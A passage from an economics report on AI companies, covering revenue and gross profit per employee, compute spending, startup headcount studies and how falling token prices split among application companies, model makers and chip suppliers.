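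Still, $0.4 million in gross profit per employee is about two and a half times the illustrative company's $162,000. A low-margin AI company can therefore be much better than a traditional one on this measure, though its lead is smaller than the tenfold lead in revenue per employee. At the average 52% margin that ICONIQ projects for AI products, gross profit would be $1.04 million per employee, more than six times the illustrative company's.

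High revenue per employee can be misleading. 鲍 reports that Cursor's gross margin was persistently negative, and a company with a negative gross margin loses money on its sales even if its revenue is $3.9 million per employee. Walker observes that revenue growth as fast as Cursor's outweighs any concern about margins, at least for a while.

The same money can also raise revenue per employee at two companies. 鲍 cites an employee who said that, early on, Cursor accounted for 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. When a programmer paid Cursor, the whole payment counted as Cursor's revenue, and the part Cursor spent on Claude counted again as Anthropic's. Both companies then looked very productive per employee.

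Gross profit per employee is a better measure than revenue per employee, but it doesn't fix the problems with contractors, outdated headcounts or lists that include only successful companies. It also depends on what a company counts as a direct cost. An AI company that books the tokens used in free trials as marketing reports a higher gross profit than if it counted them as a direct cost.

### Compute in place of staff

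The companies that make the models have some of the highest revenue per employee, but they also spend enormous amounts on computing. Epoch AI found that computing made up 57% to 70% of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing. Anthropic earned about $4.6 billion that year, so it spent over $2 for every dollar of revenue.

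OpenAI's ratio was worse, at $2.60 of costs per dollar of revenue in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, based on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Almost half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*.

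Anthropic's finances have improved a great deal in 2026, but computing still takes more than half of its revenue. In the third quarter it earned $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Per employee, at September's headcount, that comes to:

| July to September 2026 | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96B | $3.20M |
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.86B | $1.86M |
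| Left for everything else | $7.09B | $1.34M |
| Operating loss | $0.57B | $0.11M |

The $1.34 million is not gross profit, because the computing bill includes training new models as well as serving customers. Gross profit per employee would be higher. But Anthropic has to keep training new models to stay in business, so a measure that leaves training out would flatter it. (The operating loss includes about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, which may not recur on that scale.)

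At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $7.4 million per employee a year on computing, while the illustrative company spends $20,000 per employee on hosting. Anthropic's staff therefore can't reasonably be credited with all of the difference in revenue. Investors can use revenue per employee as a rough measure of efficiency at a traditional software company, which needs little besides its staff. The measure is much less useful for a company that spends three times as much on computing as on people.

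Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing faster than its staff. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that this spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year at the latest pace. Staff numbers have grown about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024. If both trends continue, computing spending per employee will rise by about half each year, and revenue per employee will probably rise too, even if the staff get no better at their jobs.

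### Seven giants and the other 493

If AI were making employees much more productive across the economy, revenue per worker should be rising at large companies too. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the "Magnificent 7" (Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and Meta) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins are rising at the seven but flat at the rest, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). Slok concludes in his note, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff" there.

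Slok's comparison undermines the idea that startups like Lovable are an early sign of what is already happening everywhere. But the rise in revenue per employee at the seven is weak evidence that AI makes their own staff more productive, because several of them sell the chips and data centres behind the AI boom. Nvidia would earn more per worker if its customers bought more chips, even if none of its employees used AI. The other 493 companies also include many technology companies, such as Salesforce, so the comparison does not cleanly separate technology from everything else.

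AI may be helping the other companies even though their revenue per worker is flat. Huang and colleagues estimated in June that the median Fortune 500 company spent well below $100 a year per employee on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Even a tenfold return on that spending would be under $1,000 per worker, which would be hard to see in the accounts of a company with several hundred thousand dollars of revenue per worker.

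Competition can also hide a productivity gain. If rival agencies all cut the price of the earlier 8-hour task to its new cost of $224, revenue per hour of the engineer's time rises from $100 to $112. The engineer completes four times as many tasks an hour, but revenue per worker rises by only 12%, all of which pays for tokens. Adjusting for general inflation would not reveal the gain, because the price of this service fell while other prices did not.

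Slok expects the payoff to remain limited because businesses depend on judgment, trust and accountability, which he thinks AI lacks. Jan Hatzius, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits. Revenue per worker across 493 very different companies can't settle that disagreement, because large gains at a few of them could barely change the average.

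## Do companies built around AI employ fewer people than similar companies?

A fairer test than a leaderboard is to compare AI startups with other startups of about the same age in the same industry, whether or not they had a hit product. Two 2026 studies made this kind of comparison. One found that startups built around AI had 12% to 25% fewer staff than their peers. The other found that after ChatGPT came out, a typical startup lost about 3% of its staff because AI could do some of its work.

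### Startups that call themselves AI companies

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies startups that joined Y Combinator, an investor that funds and trains new companies, between 2020 and 2024. Of the 2,891 startups in the sample, 990 gave themselves a public AI tag, according to Buteau's summary of the paper. Kim and Koning looked up each startup's staff in the January 2025 version of Revelio Labs' database of online job profiles, and found 77% of the startups.

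AI startups from Y Combinator had about 13 employees on average and its other startups had 42, according to *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, an article in the HR trade magazine HCAMag. Most of that gap has little to do with AI, because the AI startups were probably younger and had less time to hire. Among startups in the same industry and batch, the AI companies were 25% smaller, and they stayed smaller for at least three years after leaving Y Combinator.

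The second sample was much larger, with tens of thousands of American startups from PitchBook, a database of private investments. Startups don't tag themselves on PitchBook, so Kim and Koning trained a program to recognise AI companies from their descriptions. The program scores an AI startup higher than an ordinary one 81% of the time. The AI companies in this sample were only 12% smaller, compared with 25% in the first sample. Some of that difference could come from the program's mistakes, because putting AI companies in the wrong group makes the two groups look more alike.

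AI startups also employ a different mix of people. The right-hand column below gives a rough estimate of the change in each group's headcount, calculated by multiplying the change in its share of staff by the change in total staff. For engineers, that is 1.13 × 0.75 = 0.85, or 15% fewer people.

| Y Combinator AI startups, compared with their peers | Share of staff | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
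| All staff | | 25% fewer |
| Senior staff | about 20% higher | 10% fewer |
| Engineers | 13% higher | 15% fewer |
| Managers | about 15% lower | 36% fewer |
| Entry-level staff | about 15% lower | 36% fewer |

So these companies are "more technical" mainly because they have far fewer people in other jobs, such as sales, operations and finance. Personnel, finance, legal and operations staff now make up about 8% of a growing AI company, compared with about 15% of a typical software company five years ago, according to Snyder's hiring newsletter, *AI JD = Actually, It's Just Developers*. The median AI startup also has three levels of seniority, one fewer than its peers, according to *AI First companies*, an article by the Belgian bank BNP Paribas Fortis.

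The 25% gap is larger than the staff cuts calculated earlier for the illustrative company. Faster coding cut its staff from 50 to 45, or to 40 in the most optimistic case, but a 25% cut would leave 37 or 38. Kim and Koning also counted staff in January 2025, about a year before agents took off on OpenRouter. Faster programming is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### AI for the staff and AI in the product

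Kim and Koning describe two ways that AI could make a company smaller. In the process channel, employees use tools such as ChatGPT or Cursor to do their existing jobs faster. In the product channel, the company builds AI into what it sells, and the product does work that employees would otherwise do for customers. The illustrative company would use the process channel by buying coding agents for its engineers, and the product channel by selling an assistant that answers customers' questions.

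Gamma, the presentation company, is one of their examples. A design agency has to discuss each order with the client, design the slides and revise them, so it needs more designers when it gets more clients. AI would make the designers faster, but a person would still handle every order. Gamma's customers type in what they want and revise the slides themselves. Another example is FazeShift, whose ten employees sell software that sends invoices and chases late payments for other companies. A conventional supplier would need staff to sort out the cases its software couldn't.

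The researchers measured the process channel by checking which startups named AI tools in their job advertisements. AI startups did so 2.6 times as often as others, but naming the tools did not predict a smaller team after accounting for other differences. They measured the product channel by having a language model classify what each startup sold. Startups with AI in the product had about ten fewer employees than similar companies. The gap was widest among companies that deliver a service, such as tutoring, health care or customer support, where AI companies had about 70% fewer staff than their peers.

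The finding on the product channel makes sense, but the evidence against the process channel is weak. A startup can use Cursor every day without mentioning it in a job advertisement. Only companies that are hiring place advertisements, and those tend to be growing, so the sample could hide a link between AI tools and small teams. Most importantly, the tools of January 2025 did much less than today's agents.

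*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among American firms in general. Employment tended to fall at firms that had deployed AI in their business functions or invested in it. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' own use of AI for individual tasks made no difference to employment. However, only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs, while 66% used AI to help people with their tasks.

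Through the product channel, some of the work moves to the customer, who now revises the slides, and the company pays for tokens to do the rest. The illustrative company pays its staff $8.5 million a year, so employing 25% fewer people would save it about $2.1 million, or a little less if those who remained were more senior. If its product needed $2.1 million of tokens to replace them, the company would gain nothing. Spending that much on tokens, 21% of revenue, is quite possible, because the 52% gross margin that ICONIQ projects for AI products is 29 percentage points below the illustrative company's 81%.

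### Valuation per employee is not revenue per employee

Kim and Koning conclude that AI startups create more value per employee, because investors value them about as highly as other startups despite their smaller teams. They measured value by the price investors put on the company and did not measure revenue or profit.

A smaller team raises valuation per employee even if the company's total valuation is no higher. In the PitchBook sample, AI companies' teams were 12% smaller, which alone would make their valuation per employee about 14% higher (1 ÷ 0.88). HCAMag reports that the actual difference was 76%. If both figures cover the same companies, the AI companies' total valuations were about 55% higher (1.76 × 0.88 = 1.55), which accounts for most of the 76% difference.

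Investors may simply have been keen on AI. S&P Global (2025) found that AI companies get a higher baseline valuation regardless of size, and that this premium had more than doubled since 2019. A valuation also reflects expected future earnings, so even an accurate valuation of Gamma could be a poor measure of what its employees produce today.

Kim and Koning call their results correlational. The founders of AI startups differ from other founders in ways that could affect team size. In *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent*, a *Fortune* article about the study, Burleigh (2026) notes that AI startups cluster in Silicon Valley and hire more people with advanced degrees and prestigious former employers. Such people might run a small company whatever it sold. An experiment could rule this out, but the best-known one, described in *Mapping AI into Production*, gave 515 startups information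 about how other companies use AI. It did not assign any of them to build an AI product.

The comparison could also understate AI's effect on headcount. By January 2025, startups without AI in their products could use Copilot and ChatGPT too. If these tools let every startup manage with 10% fewer people, the percentage gap between the two groups would stay the same.

### Startups that already existed when ChatGPT came out

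Gupta and colleagues avoid some of these problems by following the same companies over time. Their startups were all founded by 2021, before anyone knew how good chatbots would become. For each startup, they took the jobs its staff held just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and used existing estimates of how much of each job AI could do:

exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff in the occupation × share of its tasks that AI could do)

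If AI could do 60% of the tasks of half the staff and 20% of the tasks of the other half, the startup's exposure would be 0.40, about the median. The researchers compared how staff numbers changed at startups with high and low exposure, adjusting for each startup's usual size and for anything that affected a whole industry or state in a given quarter, such as a fall in investment.

Their main estimate is:

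change in employment = e^(−0.078 × exposure) − 1

At an exposure of 1, meaning that AI could do every task, employment falls by 7.5%, which the paper rounds to 8%. Almost no startups are that exposed. The most exposed tenth have scores of 0.50 or more, and a score of 0.50 implies a fall of 3.8%. At the median, the fall is 3.1%. The paper gives the average exposure as 31% in its text and 39% in its summary statistics, so employment at an average startup falls by between 2.4% and 3%. These startups have about 11 employees, so the fall is roughly a third of one job. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a summary from the business school where three of the researchers work, describes the 8% as the cut made by the "most exposed" startups, which is misleading.

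The same conversion shrinks the study's other headline results:

| Effect of ChatGPT's release | At full exposure | At median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −7.5% | −3.1% |
| Employment, if a founder has a computer science degree | −19% | −8% |
| Contributions to the startup's code on GitHub | +64% | +22% |
| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales | +25% | +10% |
| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales per employee | +20% | +8% |
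| Chance of raising venture capital in a given quarter | +21% | +8% |

The second row is probably the most relevant to software companies, because their founders often have technical backgrounds. Founders who could code cut staff much more than those who couldn't. Venture capital and previous experience founding a company made no clear difference.

Startups shrank mostly because more people left, while hiring barely changed. At full exposure, the share of staff leaving each quarter rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 5.8%. Nearly half of those extra leavers still had no new job six months later, though most had found one within a year. Many of those who found work sooner took jobs that paid less or that AI was less able to do. The data come from LinkedIn profiles, so someone who forgot to update theirs would look unemployed.

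The losses were mainly among junior staff and people in hands-on roles, but the mix of staff changed only slightly. The senior share, which started at 59%, rose by 1.8 percentage points at full exposure and by about 0.7 points at the median. Employment fell by 14% at full exposure where AI could do the core tasks of people's jobs, but seems to have risen where it could do only side tasks, such as writing documentation.

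The evidence that output went up is weaker. The researchers could match only a fifth of the startups to GitHub, and the estimated 64% increase has a 95% confidence interval from a 7% fall to a 190% rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that more code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software.

The sales data cover 45% of the startups, and more than half of the yearly entries are zero, which is probably why the main results use the chance of reaching the top fifth instead of dollars. In an alternative calculation, sales per employee rose by about 25% at full exposure, which would be roughly 9% at the median. This is the closest figure in the two studies to a controlled estimate of revenue per employee.

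More exposed startups also raised more money. The chance of a late-stage funding round rose by 59% at full exposure, but from a base of only 0.55% a quarter. Total money raised rose by about 50%, although that estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

The timing raises some doubt about whether AI caused the decline. Employment began to fall in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot was new and much less capable than today's models. Carta's *Is AI Actually Taking Startup Jobs* attributes most of the decline in startup team size between 2022 and 2023 to founders being more careful with money, and suggests that companies were also using more consultants and overseas contractors. Gupta and colleagues tested several of these explanations and still found a fall in employment when they left out technology companies, startups with venture capital, or California and New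 York. The fall was still about 6% at full exposure after they accounted for remote work and jobs that could move abroad.

The fall was also about the same size without startups whose descriptions mentioned generative AI, so it can't come from companies switching to AI products. The fall is therefore evidence for the process channel, which Kim and Koning didn't detect. Both results can be right, because job advertisements are too crude a measure to pick up a 3% difference in staff.

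### Why the gap is 25% and not tenfold

A company with 25% fewer staff and the same revenue has 1.33 times the revenue per employee. To reach ten times, it would need 90% fewer staff. This table does the same calculation for the other comparisons, assuming equal revenue:

| Comparison | Staff | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Existing startups at median exposure, after ChatGPT | 3% fewer | 1.03× |
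| AI startups in PitchBook | 12% fewer | 1.14× |
| AI startups at Y Combinator | 25% fewer | 1.33× |
| AI startups that deliver services | about 70% fewer | 3.3× |
| Legion Health compared with Intellect | 94% fewer | 16× |

The last row shows two mental health companies from Kim and Koning's paper that Meyer cites in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*. Legion Health, which uses language models to help provide psychiatry, has 28 employees, while Intellect, which relies on human therapists, has 446. Meyer calls that gap "the entire argument in a single comparison", but the average gap for services is about a fifth as large, and a patient who sees a human therapist may be getting a different service.

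Headline figures, like the leaderboards, compare the most successful companies with the average. David George, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, puts the gap in revenue per employee at five to ten times in TBPN Digest's *David George on AI-native companies running 5-10x revenue per employee* (2026). He was talking about companies with $100 million to $1 billion of revenue, a level most startups never reach. The same source gives a range of $500,000 to $5 million per employee against a benchmark of $400,000, so the low end is only 1.25 times the benchmark.

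Gamma's revenue per employee is 14 times SaaS Capital's median. If building around AI made its team 25% smaller than it would otherwise have been, that accounts for a factor of 1.33. The remaining factor of 10.5 comes mostly from high sales of a popular product, and partly from using annualised revenue and from hiring that lags behind sales. AI may have helped make the product popular. The 25% gap in staff doesn't measure how much AI adds to sales, so the true effect on revenue per employee could well be larger than 1.33 times for some companies. But Kim and Koning did not measure sales, and the best figure from Gupta and colleagues for AI's effect on sales is about 9%.

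Founding teams haven't shrunk much either. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares new firms in areas with high and low levels of AI. New firms in the high-AI areas had about two executives on average, and after ChatGPT's release that average fell by 0.016 relative to the low-AI areas, or about one executive for every 62 firms.

### Can the effect be seen in national job figures?

Esposito and Zhang looked for the same pattern in 72 industries across the American economy, using government records of jobs gained and lost at workplaces from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. They scored each industry by the share of its tasks that a language model could do in half the time, and compared industries within the same broad sector.

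The estimates show no clear pattern. Existing workplaces had an estimated 1.1 percentage points more job losses for each standard deviation of exposure, and new ones had an estimated 0.2 points more job gains, but both estimates were too imprecise to show an effect.

This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues. One standard deviation of exposure in the industry data is 0.125, which in their formula gives a fall in employment of about 1%, almost exactly what Esposito and Zhang estimated for existing workplaces. The match is partly luck, because the two studies measure exposure differently and older firms seem to have cut employment less than startups. But a test with a standard error of 1.9 could not have reliably detected a 1% effect, even one that occurred in every industry. The job figures do rule out a sudden drop on the scale of the 4.6% that Esposito and Zhang's model predicts if AI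 improves all at once.

The effect is easier to see among young workers. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cited by Esposito and Zhang, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to other workers. By August 2026, Revelio Labs' tracker, which applies the same method to online profiles, showed a gap of 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages. Such a drop may barely show in an industry's total employment. If young people in exposed jobs made up 5% of an industry's staff, a 20% fall in their number would lower the total by only 1%.

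That fits the shortage of entry-level staff at Kim and Koning's startups, although AI isn't the only reason that technology companies have fewer young workers. Burleigh reports figures from Pave, which sells software for managing pay. At large listed technology companies, the share of staff aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025. A hiring freeze alone would cause much of that drop, because someone who was 25 in January 2023 was 27 or 28 by August 2025. But it can't explain all of the change, because the average age rose by 5.1 years in just over two and a half years, about twice as fast as it would if nobody had joined or left.

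Other evidence points to little or no effect so far. A Danish study that Esposito and Zhang cite found no effect on pay or hours two years after workers started using chatbots, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. In Revelio's data, firms that adopted AI seem to have been adding staff faster than other firms, perhaps because growing firms are more likely to adopt it. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that new startups in exposed industries were smaller but numerous enough to raise total employment. Gupta and colleagues found that new startups roughly made up for the jobs lost at existing ones.

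Executives don't expect AI to change employment much. Those surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) thought it would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger companies anticipated cuts and smaller ones expected to add a few people.

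The data on startups are older than most of these figures. Kim and Koning's headcounts stop in January 2025 and Gupta and colleagues' in August 2025, before the use of agents rose sharply in 2026. Agents could have widened the gap since then, because AI companies had cut engineers the least and agents are best at engineers' work. They could also have narrowed it, because a startup with no AI in its product can use them just as easily.

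## Who keeps the savings when tokens get cheaper?

A company that builds AI into its product may need fewer staff, but it has to buy the tokens its customers use. Suppose the illustrative company, which has $10 million in revenue, adds an assistant whose tokens cost $3 million a year, or 30% of revenue. Its gross margin falls from 81% to 51%. If token prices then halve and nothing else changes, the token bill falls to $1.5 million and the gross margin rises to 66%.

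When tokens get cheaper, something else usually changes too. Customers use the assistant more, the engineers switch it to a better model, or a rival with the same savings cuts its prices.

| | Revenue | Tokens | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the product | $10.0M | $0 | $8.1M | 81% |
| With the assistant | $10.0M | $3.0M | $5.1M | 51% |
| Token prices halve | $10.0M | $1.5M | $6.6M | 66% |
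| Prices halve, but customers use twice as many tokens | $10.0M | $3.0M | $5.1M | 51% |
| Prices halve, but half the work moves to a newer model at three times the price | $10.0M | $3.0M | $5.1M | 51% |
| Prices halve, but the company charges 15% less to match a rival | $8.5M | $1.5M | $5.1M | 60% |

Heavier use, the newer model and the price cut each cost the company the whole $1.5 million. The loss from the price cut is the easiest to overlook, because gross margin is still 60%, nine points higher than before tokens got cheaper. But gross profit, which pays the engineers and salespeople, is back at $5.1 million. In each case customers get the benefit, through more use, better answers or a lower price.

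Nicolo thinks choosing a model is a new kind of problem for software founders. A cheaper model protects the margin, but customers may leave for a rival with a better product. Many companies therefore send routine requests to small models and only the hard ones to frontier models. If the illustrative company could handle 80% of its requests with a model at a tenth of the price, its $3 million bill would fall to $840,000 and its gross margin would be 73%, a bigger saving than it would get by waiting for prices to halve.

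### What AI products earn

Real AI products have margins close to the illustrative company's. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) gives an average gross margin on AI products of 45% for 2025, and an earlier edition gave 41% for 2024. The executives surveyed for the 2026 report projected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. ICONIQ, which invests in software companies, surveyed about 305 executives in the second quarter of 2026, all at software companies that build AI products. The previous edition had about as many respondents, from companies with under $5 million to over $1 billion of annualised revenue, and 85% of the companies were based in North America, according to SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI* (2026).

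The fastest-growing startups had much lower margins in 2025 than steadier ones. Bessemer Venture Partners' *State of AI 2025* (2025) describes ten startups that averaged about $40 million of annualised revenue in their first year of sales and $125 million in their second. Their gross margins averaged about 25% and were often negative. A steadier group, which took four years to reach $100 million, had margins of 60%. The fast growers had about seven times as much revenue per employee ($1.13 million against $164,000), but less than three times as much gross profit per employee (about $283,000 against $98,000).

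The executives in ICONIQ's survey credit the improvement to cheaper inference, better routing between models and growing revenue. SaaStr's *The Builder’s Economy* (2026) concludes that pricing power had little to do with it. So application companies do seem to be keeping part of the fall in token prices. That may not raise their overall margins, though, because AI products are also becoming a bigger part of what they sell. This table assumes that everything else they sell earns 80%:

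| | AI products' share of revenue | Gross margin on AI products | Gross margin of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32% | 45% | 69% |
| 2026, projected | 42% | 53% | 69% |
| 2027, projected | 53% | 59% | 69% |

AI products earn 14 points more by 2027, and the company as a whole earns the same 69% throughout. (The revenue shares are unweighted averages that leave out AI-native companies, so the calculation is rough.)

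Some startups also report gross margins that are too high because they book part of their token bill as marketing, according to The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*. If the illustrative company did this with $1 million of its $3 million token bill, it would report a gross margin of 61% instead of 51%.

### Cursor's costs and its suppliers

According to The Information, Cursor spent $123 on direct costs for every $100 of revenue in the quarter to January 2026, a gross margin of minus 23%. The margin turned positive only in the spring. Sales kept growing fast, and Sacra estimates that annualised revenue reached $4 billion in May, so the $2.7 billion used earlier to calculate Cursor's revenue per employee in June may be too low.

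Much of the loss came from individual programmers on flat subscriptions. evisdev's blog post *AI Unit Economics* describes an older Cursor plan that cost $20 a month and included 500 requests. At the post's rough estimate of 4 cents a request, a programmer who used all 500 cost Cursor the entire $20. Agents made this worse. The median coding session in *TraceLab* cost 61 cents, so 33 such sessions would use up the $20. Newcomer, a newsletter about startups, reported that a small group of heavy users ran up huge Anthropic bills, which Cursor had to pay.

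Cursor changed its prices and its models. Its 2026 plans cost $20, $60 or $200 a month and cap usage, according to Komo's *AI Developer Tools*. Large companies pay for seats plus usage, which earns Cursor far better margins, and Sacra estimates that they now provide about 60% of its revenue. In April 2026 the enterprise business had a positive gross margin but the individual plans still lost money, according to a TechCrunch report that devtake (2026) summarises.

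In March 2026 Cursor released its own coding model, Composer 2, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic was charging ten times as much for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*.

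A cheap model like this can change the margin quickly. Suppose all of the $123 went to other companies' models and Composer cost Cursor a tenth as much for the same work. Moving 21% of the work to Composer would save $23 and bring the gross margin to zero. Moving two thirds of it would bring the margin to about 50%. Sacra credits Composer and cheaper routing for the slight profit Cursor was making by April. But Composer's price isn't necessarily what it costs Cursor to run, and gross margin excludes training costs.

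Cursor had another reason to want its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI supply Cursor with models and also sell rival coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion of annualised revenue by early 2026, according to PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026), while Cursor had about $2 billion in February. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that relying on these suppliers gives them influence over Cursor's costs. It adds that Cursor's revenue can grow without its margin improving, because each extra request goes through the same expensive models.

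Model suppliers can also undercut the companies that build on their models. Suppose a job takes $1 of chip time and Anthropic sells the tokens for $2. If Anthropic charges a programmer $2 for the job in Claude Code, it has $1 left for its other costs. Cursor would have nothing left if it charged the same price for the job on the same model, because it would pay Anthropic $2 for the tokens.

In April 2026 Cursor gave SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the right to buy it for $60 billion. The deal gave Cursor a large supply of chips for training and gave xAI data on how programmers edit code, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. SpaceX committed to the purchase in June and paid entirely in shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). When the takeover closed on 14 August, Cursor (2026) promised customers more capable models at lower cost.

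Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to distrust of Musk's companies, which OpenAI accuses of breaking earlier contracts. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of owner. On 3 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI had reversed the decision and would keep its models in the product, which SpaceX now calls Grok Build. The dispute was not about price, but for three months Cursor's customers expected to lose one of the two main families of models they were paying for.

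It is now harder to tell whether Cursor makes money. Revenue at SpaceX's AI business nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), but that total combines Cursor with the Grok models and a large business renting out computing power.

### Seats, usage and results

Most business software companies charge by the seat, meaning a fixed monthly fee for each user. This worked well when an extra hour of use cost almost nothing. But AI makes heavy users expensive to serve, as happened at Cursor, and a product that does people's work reduces the number of seats a customer needs. Suppose a customer has 40 support staff and pays $50 a month for each, or $24,000 a year. If the software gets good enough for 30 people to do the work, the customer pays $18,000 a year for a better product.

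Software companies are therefore adding other kinds of charges. In ICONIQ's survey, the share of companies charging for usage rose from 35% to 42% in six months, and the share charging for outcomes, such as a solved support question, rose from 18% to 23%. Subscriptions are still the most common method at 57%, and the average company combines 1.7 methods. GitHub used to charge the same for a quick chat as for a long job by an agent, but it recently began billing for tokens (Rajaram, 2026, *7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem*). In September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that she would like large customers to pay only for completed work, Roytburg reports.

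The method of charging decides who gets the first benefit of a fall in token prices. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 questions a month for a customer, at 10 cents of tokens each, or $1,000. The seller could charge a flat $2,000, or twice the cost of the tokens, or 25 cents for each of the 8,000 questions that the assistant solves. Each method brings in $2,000 and leaves $1,000 after paying for tokens. This is what the seller has left when conditions change:

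| | Flat fee | Twice the token cost | 25 cents per solved question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Token prices halve | $1,500 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Customers ask twice as many questions | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Each question takes three times as many tokens | −$1,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |

If token prices halve, a seller that charges a percentage mark-up on tokens passes on the whole saving and loses half its gross profit. A seller that charges per solved question keeps the saving until a rival offers a lower price, but it takes the risk that the work needs more tokens than expected. One company in ICONIQ's survey budgeted 10 cents for each run of an agent but paid more than $1.50, because the agent kept retrying and correcting itself.

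Christina Cacioppo, the chief executive of Vanta, which sells compliance software, told Rajaram that customers who see a fourfold mark-up on Claude tokens ask whether the product is four times as good as Claude. Vanta pays for the tokens itself and accepts a lower margin. About a quarter of its customers use its agent, and Cacioppo expects retention to improve noticeably if three quarters do. Vanta is in the minority, however. SaaStr reports that 84% of companies that charge for usage pass at least some of the token cost to customers, and 15% absorb all of it.

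Charging for results also works only when the seller controls the result. Rajaram, who invests in software companies, gives the example of an AI salesperson. Companies that buy one want meetings with likely customers, but a well-written email can fail because the company's own product is poor. The seller does better to charge per email at first and move towards charging per meeting as it takes over more of the job. Google made a similar choice when it charged advertisers for clicks rather than sales.

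### Splitting the savings four ways

The customer pays an application company, which buys tokens from a model maker, which pays suppliers for chips and data centres. When better algorithms halve the chip time a job needs, any of these four can keep the savings.

Suppose the illustrative company's customers pay it $10 million, it pays a model maker $3 million for tokens, and the model maker pays $1.5 million for chip time. Better algorithms then halve the chip time, which frees $750,000. Depending on who has to compete, the payments could change like this:

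| | Customers pay | Application company keeps | Model maker keeps | Chips and data centres get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0M | $7.0M | $1.5M | $1.5M |
| Model maker holds its price | $10.0M | $7.0M | $2.25M | $0.75M |
| Model makers compete and token prices halve | $10.0M | $8.5M | $0.75M | $0.75M |
| Application companies compete too | $8.5M | $7.0M | $0.75M | $0.75M |
| Chips are scarce and their rent doubles | $10.0M | $7.0M | $1.5M | $1.5M |

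If token prices halve, the application company gains $1.5 million. Half of that comes from better technology, and the other half used to be the model maker's margin. The savings from technology can continue as algorithms improve, even after the model maker has no more margin to give up.

Chip makers have done very well so far. Battery Ventures' *State of AI 2025* (2025) put gross margins on AI chips at about 75% and described margins on AI applications as often compressed. Chip rents have risen during 2026 even as token prices fell, so owners of existing data centres are also getting part of the saving. SpaceX signed contracts in the second quarter to supply $14.1 billion of computing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*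 (2026). Anthropic therefore seems to supply Cursor, compete with it and rent computers from its owner, SpaceX.

Building data centres is riskier than selling chips, because the owner has to borrow first and find customers later. SpaceX's AI business lost $1.26 billion in the same quarter. According to Roytburg, Morgan Stanley warned that up to $300 billion of bonds financing new data centres could be vulnerable if token prices don't keep up.

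Model makers have kept some pricing power, though it seems to be shrinking. Anthropic's customers on Ramp paid nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI's throughout 2026, though some of the difference may come from customers' choice of models and use of caching. Ara Kharazian at Ramp told Roytburg that Anthropic's advantage was "wearing down" as OpenAI won more of the usage with lower prices.

### How much competition passes on

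Application companies mostly buy the same tokens, so when prices fall, their rivals' costs fall too. A model by the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot gives a rough idea of what happens next. It assumes that *n* companies sell the same product and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The price settles at:

price = (*a* + sum of the sellers' costs per unit) ÷ (*n* + 1)

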